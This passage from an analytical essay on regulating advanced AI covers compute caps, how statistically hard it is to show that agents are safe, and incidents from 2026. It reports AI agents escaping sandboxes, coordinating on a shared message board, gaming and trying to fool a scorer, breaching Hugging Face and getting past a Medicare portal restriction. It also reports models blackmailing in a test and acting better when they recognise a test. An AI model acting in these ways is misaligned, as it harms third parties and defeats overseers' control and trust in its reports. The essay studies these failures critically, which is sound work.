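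Governments would then cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Aguirre's rough conversion. A cluster that size, working at full speed, would reach the training cap in about 116 days. When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, nobody had yet used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model.

The chips would help to enforce the caps. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and AI chips could have something similar. A chip might need a licence for a certain amount of computation and stop when the licence ran out. It might connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also reveal its location by answering a coded message. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than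 300 kilometres from the sender.

The speed cap is looser than it sounds. A model with 500 billion parameters needs roughly 10¹² FLOP per token, so at the cap it could in theory produce 100 million tokens a second, about as much as 30 million people talking at once. Real hardware would produce fewer, but still a great many. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is a blunt tool, and that it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He therefore also proposes liability and licensing.

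A developer of a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, whether or not it had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible and leave the companies to divide the cost. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and in the worst cases could go to prison. Ordinary liability would still apply to a system that was weak, narrow or passive, that used less than a tenth of the capped computation, or that came with good enough guarantees of safety. Aguirre expects companies to avoid building AGI so that they face only ordinary liability. He favors liability partly because it could take effect quickly, whereas the EU took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into force. But he doesn't think lawsuits can prevent a catastrophe, so he also proposes five tiers of regulation.

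| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
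| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would allow AGI in tier RT-3 if its developer could give a numerical limit on the risk and a convincing reason to believe the number. Nobody can do that for a frontier model today, so in practice the tier would be a ban until somebody could. The ban in tier RT-4 would last until countries agreed to raise the caps.

### Could safety work make disaster worse?

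Most supporters of prohibition think that safeguards are inadequate. Three philosophers have argued that some safeguards are actively harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse. They call their version for AI the Non-Deterministic Argument:

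1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. "Non-deterministic" here means that the argument works with expected damage and so allows for luck, such as whether a falling climber lands on a pillow or a spike. It doesn't refer to models giving varied answers. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

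The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the damage grows. Suppose an AI system would fail this year and kill 20,000 people. A safeguard might prevent the failure altogether, but otherwise it would only delay the failure until it would kill 2 million. The safeguard would reduce expected deaths only if its chance of preventing the failure exceeded 99 per cent. If the later failure would kill only 30,000, a chance of just over one in three would be enough.

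One of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider comes from optimists, who reject the premise that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that precision is harder to achieve than destruction. They add that even if safety matched danger on average, danwould sometimes get ahead, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they fall well short of showing that 10,000 deaths are certain.

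People who favour mitigation want to limit the damage when AGI fails, as a net does when a climber falls. The philosophers reply that damage is harder to undo than to prevent and that some of it, such as death, is permanent. They accept that one measure can both prevent and limit harm, as handles fixed to the rock can both prevent and soften a fall, and that such a measure could be worthwhile. Sanyal and colleagues' firebreaks might be an example.

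The remaining replies look beyond the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much deadlier, but it still saves 2,000 lives. The philosophers agree, but say AI may be different. A small early disaster might prevent a larger one, while a good safety record might attract money and bring the larger one closer. Both effects are possible, but neither is certain enough to make safety work a mistake in general.

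The argument is more persuasive about safeguards that mainly help get a stronger model onto the market. It doesn't count against limits on AI's power. A commenter on an online copy of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract pointed out that the main safety measure many campaigners want is a halt to development, which would keep AI from becoming more powerful. The paper doesn't settle on a policy, but it mentions bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

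### Objections to a ban

Lawmakers would struggle to define what they were banning. *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein, notes that a law allowing current systems but not AGI would have a fuzzy boundary. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on programming languages clearer still, but both would outlaw much that is harmless. Aguirre's solution is to ban outright only what officials can measure. This works for the caps but not for tier RT-3, where somebody must decide what counts as "strong". He counts autonomy as strong if a system can carry out long, complex tasks without much human oversight, and intelligence as strong if it matches human experts. Some of the agents on sale in 2026 arguably meet both tests and are general as well, so his plan might restrict existing products.

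Compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, a hundredth of the cap. He admits that if frontier models gained efficiency as quickly, a fixed cap wouldn't be useful for long. Regulators could keep lowering it, but they would then have to control ever smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. A cap would also give developers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Aguirre defends the cap mainly as a way to gain time, after which governments might have to regulate capabilities directly.

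A ban could delay cures and other benefits. Aguirre thinks that "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of his three properties, could provide most of them. AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. If some benefits do require AGI, he says, humanity can wait, and almost everyone will still enjoy them later. This understates the harm of waiting, because about 60 million people die each year, and earlier cures might have saved some of them. Aguirre acknowledges that slower medical progress would do harm but thinks the risk of losing everything is worse. He also admits that it is hard to keep AI systems as tools, since a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent.

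Some people would evade the law. American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s didn't stop copies from spreading abroad, and a trained model is just as easy to copy. Hardware is harder to smuggle in bulk. Aguirre points out that ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips and TSMC manufactures most of the chips, so governments could enforce a cap through a few firms. Inspectors would need to see how much computation a customer used, but not the data or the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about intrusive enforcement still applies, and Aguirre concedes that his scheme would raise concerns about surveillance. A developer could also move to a country without a cap, so at least the United States and China would have to agree to the plan.

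### Support for prohibition in late 2026

Bengio and Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, backed the proposal in *Science*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, both signed it. The ban would still allow companies to build an AGI that only matched people.

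In late 2026, legislators and their advisers were asking for less than a ban on AGI. "Guardrails for growth", published by a House of Commons committee, does not recommend a general ban. California's expert panel recommended a shutdown power, which is also narrower than a ban. Under either proposal, a company could keep trying to build AGI until an official stopped it.

Amodei's position has also changed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote him saying in a 2024 interview, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By November 2026 he was proposing legal measures to manage the pace of development, though not a ban. The three philosophers count disagreement about the danger among the main obstacles to a ban, along with the temptation to profit from AI and the fear that rivals will keep developing it.

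They think accidents could change this. An accident would be more likely to lead to a ban if it was large, an AI system had clearly caused it, and developers couldn't have avoided it with a small adjustment. AI agents clearly carried out the attacks of 2026, but the damage was far short of a catastrophe, and developers responded as though better safeguards would solve the problem.

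## Whether testing can show how safe a variable system is

Governments that neither ban AGI nor demand proof of safety will have to judge AI systems largely by testing them. With a non-deterministic system, testers have to estimate a failure rate over many runs. For rare and serious harms, the number of runs they need soon becomes impractical.

### What a clean record leaves open

If a system's failure rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers who see no failures rule out any value of p that would make that result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

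After 10,000 clean runs, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system used 100 million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Society might tolerate that many rude replies, but not that many deleted medical records. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 runs aren't enough to establish this. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean runs. A single failure in the original 10,000 would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

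*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes four rough levels of assurance by the failure rates they support. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the rule of three to those rates, assuming 1,000 machines that each complete one run a minute.

| Assurance | Failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
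| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | About 2 days |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Nearly 6 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | About 5,700 years |

Airliners need strong assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that risks to human existence might need exceptional assurance. Chatbots are easier to test than airliners because a computer can cheaply produce millions of short answers. Agents lose most of this advantage because their runs take longer. If each run took eight hours, even 3 million runs would occupy 1,000 machines for nearly three years.

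### How agents break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent and that test conditions match real use. Neither is likely to be true of agents.

A tester might reach 10,000 runs by putting an agent through 100 scenarios 100 times each. The tester learns a lot about random variation within those scenarios. But if some scenarios always cause a failure and others never do, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has only 100 independent results. The limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. Agents in real use can also affect one another. A misleading message from one agent could reach thousands of others, so a long period without failures might end with thousands of failures at once.

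Making tests match real use is harder still. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must choose cases at random from the conditions the system will actually meet, reproduce those conditions accurately and score every result correctly. If a test omits a kind of task that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and an agent fails 5 per cent of those tasks, the agent could pass all 10,000 test runs and then fail 50,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily uses.

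Attackers also choose their requests deliberately and can repeat them. If a forbidden request succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a program that makes 30,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Old test results are useful only while the system stays the same. An agent may store notes that change its later behaviour, and strictly speaking, no earlier runs count once the model is updated. Testing errors matter too. If the scoring program misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 apparently clean runs doubles to 6 in 10,000. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, in September 2026 because it had configured the test incorrectly.

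In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue that no test set, however large, can show how a deep-learning model will behave in future. They say regulators in other fields can generalise from tests because they have a causal theory. The force in a crash depends on how sharply the car slows down, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory links a model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another. They imagine a talking toy that refuses every request containing the word "help". It passes a safety test because all the dangerous requests in the test happen to contain that word, but it might still answer a dangerous request that doesn't.

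The toy is a good warning about badly chosen tests, but the general claim is too strong. If the testers had drawn a large random sample of children's real requests, some dangerous requests would have lacked the word "help" and the toy would have failed. Random sampling works without a causal theory, as it does in trials of drugs that nobody fully understands. Testers need a theory to predict behaviour in conditions they haven't sampled, and agents constantly meet new conditions.

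### How aviation and road regulators handle the problem

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a modern type can therefore have no more than about one such failure per billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could show that software fails so rarely. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so 1,000 copies running continuously would need more than a century to complete that many.

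Testing alone is also a weak basis for prediction. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing, and about a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10n.

Aviation regulators therefore examine the design as well. Engineers list what could go wrong, write requirements to prevent it, and show that the finished software meets those requirements and does nothing else that is dangerous. This might give 95 per cent confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Testing can then support predictions over much longer periods. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 5 per cent, after n hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next 10n hours is below 4 per cent. A manufacturer that needs confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service could therefore test for 10,000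 hours, then use each year's record to support the next year's flights.

The calculation depends on prior confidence, which comes from understanding the design almost completely. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so its developer can't make the same calculation.

Cars have to meet a lower standard, but testing still takes too long. In 2016 researchers at RAND calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and applying the rule of three to that rate gives the same answer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. People may also expect automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote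 Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be inadequate. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said that 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

Regulators have approached learned components in different ways. A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration separates software that engineers train and then freeze from software that keeps learning in service. An AGI that learned after its release would be in the second, harder category. The European Union's aviation agency, which began consulting on detailed guidance for machine learning in November 2025, asks for evidence about the training data and process as well as test results. The American road safety regulator relies more on experience. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, while the regulator collects crash reports and oversees recalls, such as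 Waymo's over stopped school buses.

How much engineers learn from experience depends on how many different faults a system has. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail once in a million uses, so each would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. In the first, a single fault causes every failure, and engineers could repair it. In the second, there are 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Engineers would have seen about 1,000 of these faults after a billion uses, and repairing them all would prevent only 1 per cent of future failures. Language models are probably closer to the second system, because users keep finding new ways round their safeguards after developers block the old ones.

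Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can't yet give strong assurance about an AI component itself. They recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, like the checker on the water tank. But some guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. A guard that keeps a drone inside a boundary needs only the drone's position, whereas one that stops a car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist. Engineers may not know what a general-purpose AI system will be used for, so they can't list all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby think effective guards for AGI are infeasible.

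Bloomfield and Rushby also think AI developers put far too little effort into assurance, given the dangers those developers describe. Assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing the software. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby call this "woefully incommensurate" with the claimed risk. Red-teaming can find serious problems, but it can't show that a system's failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

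### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

For each prompt, testers can estimate the chance of a harmful answer as well as record a pass or a fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful one. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

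For example, the riskiest 1 per cent of prompts in a test might each have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep falling by the same proportion each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about 2.67, or a chance of roughly 1 in 470, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. A developer could therefore discover a serious weakness even if every answer in the test was harmless.

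Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. This is an important improvement, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

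The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, although these answers may not match an agent's actions. Jones and colleagues found that small risks can add up even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

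The forecasts extended at most a thousandfold beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily uses is a factor of 100,000, so a regulator would have to assume that the pattern held beyond the range studied. The experiments also used Claude models that were several generations old by late 2026. More seriously, Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the prompts simulating real use from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies. Their method reduces the number of test runs needed, but the tests must still resemble real use.

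### When two tests rank the same models differently

Common failures are much easier to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five sometimes broke the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview cheated least often, in 7.8 per cent.

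With 475 runs, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about 3 percentage points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. The results for the three OpenAI models ranged only from 11.4 to 14.1 per cent, and chance could explain that spread.

But even a precise failure rate may not predict how often a system will fail in another setting. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent.

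OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* ranks the two models the other way round. In simulated browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that in one simulation Astra received 34 serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra received more warnings than Sol in that simulation for searching for passwords and other credentials.

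Assuming Sol did the same number of tasks, Astra was about half as likely as Sol to misbehave seriously in that simulation and more than four times as likely in AISI's. Both results can be right, because the models had different opportunities to do harm in the two simulations. But neither model has a single failure rate that a regulator could put on a label. A law that set a maximum rate would also have to specify the test, or developers could choose the one that made their model look safest.

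### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a language model might learn similar behaviour during training without anyone intending it.

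There is evidence that this has begun. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against acting covertly. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

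Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2025 when it gave models an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model behave better, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough that regulators should be wary of a low failure rate from an obviously artificial test.

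OpenAI looked for "metagaming" in Astra, meaning reasoning about how people grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI says it currently counts such reasoning only when the model writes it in its chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. The count would therefore leave out any case where the model recognised a test but did not write that it had. OpenAI acknowledges that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

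Bad test results are more informative than good ones. A model that attacks a simulated company has shown that it can and sometimes will do so, which may be enough reason to delay its release. Good behaviour could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. More realistic tests would help distinguish the two, but they are expensive and, as Cohen and colleagues warned, can themselves be dangerous. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting, but by then the public is already exposed.

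### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators are asking for evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. They accept that these tests can support some claims, and distinguish those from the claims that tests can't support.

| Claim about a model | Can tests of its behaviour support it? |
|---|---|
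| Its bias or its errors stay within stated limits | Yes |
| It has a particular capability | Yes |
| It has no hidden objective | Not sufficiently |
| It does not deceive people | Not sufficiently |

They argue, much as Arvan does, that a model that hid an objective throughout a test would leave the same record as one that had no hidden objective. This is true if the model hides the objective perfectly. A less careful model would sometimes reveal it, so a test that finds no sign of a hidden objective can still be evidence against one. The strength of that evidence depends on how good models are at hiding objectives, which is also what testers are trying to find out.

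Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access evaluators would need to check a claim and the access they have. The lowest level on their scale of access is asking the model questions and reading the developer's documents. The next levels are seeing some of the model's internal activity, seeing all its parameters and training data, and having the special powers of a state. They compared the access implied by 21 laws, guidelines and company policies with what outside evaluators usually get. They used green where evaluators could routinely check the claims, amber where they could do so partly or with special arrangements, and red where they would need access they don't currently have.

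Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber and three red. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme for properties such as bias and robustness, was rated partly green because tests can measure most of its criteria. A United Nations resolution received no colour.

These ratings depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original texts and relied on summaries and other secondary sources for the rest. They gave California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models the same access code, but coloured SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. The red rating depends on reading SB 53 as requiring developers to know that their models have no hidden objectives, though by Seth and Sankarapu's own account the law explicitly requires only a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risk. They mention four red entries in their text,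 but their table has only three.

They tested whether changing five disputed amber ratings would affect the overall result. Even if all five became green for claims that tests can measure, 17 of the 21 documents would still have a gap for some other claim. This suggests the result doesn't depend on those five ratings, but the check doesn't test the assumption that the documents require proof of hidden properties. The coding is therefore weak evidence about how badly particular laws are written. The argument about hidden objectives is stronger and doesn't depend on the coding.

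To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If deception were rare, most flagged answers would still be honest. Among a million answers of which 100 were deceptive, a probe would flag nearly all 100, along with about 10,000 honest ones. It would be more useful for choosing which answers people should investigate than for deciding whether a model was safe.

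Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a narrow claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with a probe of the model's internal activity, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that changes parts of the internal activity to find which ones produce the refusals. An outside evaluator repeats the work on secure hardware and publishes the result, even if it can't reproduce the developer's findings.

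This seems worth trying, because several kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one. But Seth and Sankarapu think that only part of the plan is feasible today, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full version is not yet practical for models with more than 405 billion parameters, and the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear in large models first. They also accept that a developer could train a model to produce convincing internal evidence without making the model safer.

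### Safety cases and the limits of combining evidence

Few developers would claim that one test shows a system is safe. Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a safety case can combine: experiments, studies of a model's inner workings, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, formal proofs, records of real use, and analysis based on models of the system. They also want each claim linked explicitly to its evidence, so that a reviewer can find any weak step.

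Comparison is especially useful where nobody knows the right answer. A government that uses AI to assess bids for contracts, as in Lee and colleagues' case study, may not have a correct score for each bid. It could still check whether the AI does worse than the officials who would otherwise do the work. But a good result would show only that the AI is no worse than the existing process, which may never have been assessed for safety.

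Combining evidence works best when the different kinds have different weaknesses. If three checks each independently miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three are tests that the model can recognise, they could fail together, and the chance that all three miss it could still be 20 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask both how much evidence there is and what could make all of it wrong at once.

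Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for claims that tests can measure, but not yet for the absence of hidden objectives. They point out that aviation and medicine can rely on physics and chemistry to limit what a product might do, while frontier AI has no comparable limits. Bloomfield and Rushby say the argument in any safety case should have no gaps, and no credible new information should be able to overturn it. They don't think a case for trusting an AI model itself could meet this standard in most current applications, though they admit that many uses of AI need less assurance.

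Developers sometimes try to make a safety case that doesn't depend on the model's goals. One way is to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm. Tests can support this fairly well if testers work hard to bring out the model's full abilities and it doesn't deliberately underperform. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and the developer of an AGI could make it for few harms.

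Another kind of argument is that controls around the model would limit the damage even if it were hostile. Testers can then concentrate on the controls, for instance by asking skilled people and other AI models to break through them. This evidence doesn't depend on the model behaving honestly in a test, but it is reliable only if the testers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model is. Nobody could be sure of that with an AGI more capable than its testers.

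## Whether safeguards held in the incidents of 2026

The controls around AI models had an unplanned test in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic entered computer systems without authorisation. Two of the break-ins left enough records to follow almost day by day. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

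### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

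The trouble had started two months earlier. According to its August technical report, OpenAI had accidentally given some agents in training tasks that required files they couldn't access. Some looked for a way out of their sandboxes, and several began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that many sandboxes shared. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the internet access and the messages around the same time.

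On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board.

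Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began the investigation that traced the attack to its own agents only after another internal alert on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

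Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises and wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

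Accounts of what the agents were trying to do differ slightly. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would not stop an agent from trying to fool the scorer.

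Nobody involved has suggested that the agents meant harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A sandbox still has to contain an agent regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

### Where the controls gave way

OpenAI had in effect built partitions of the kind Sanyal and colleagues recommend, with a separate sandbox for each run. But the shared service connected the sandboxes, so what one agent discovered could soon reach hundreds of others. Partitions connected in this way can still contain some failures, but probably not agents that can use the connection.

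The monitoring worked better than the containment. It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and the first came two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't grasp the importance of the message board in early July, and accepts in hindsight that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

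OpenAI's staff could have halted the run on 27 June but decided not to, which matters for laws that require a stop button. A legal power to stop the agents would have made no difference that day unless the law or the company's own rules also specified when someone had to use it.

OpenAI was still shutting down versions of the model nine days after it connected its agents with the attack. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

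OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models involved.

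OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than the test was. In its shorter account, it also describes the models as operating "under reduced safeguards". When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its automatic review system, run on records of the attack, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

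These are OpenAI's own tests, done after the event. But suppose they are right, and a safeguard reduces an agent's chance of breaking out from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. If 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one gets out is still about 70 per cent. When agents can pass on what they find, one breakout may be enough for others to follow.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identify. Six days is a short time, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

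### Ninety-seven days in Australia

On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching public spending on medicine. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and opened both public and non-public files.

The damage was small. OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that visits to three other Australian sites appeared to have been entirely normal. However, one of the three belonged to the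 Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and according to a later timeline, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

The timeline draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Readers can use it to divide the delay before the public heard of the breach into stages.

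| Who knew | Dates in eastern Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI only | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI and the government | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

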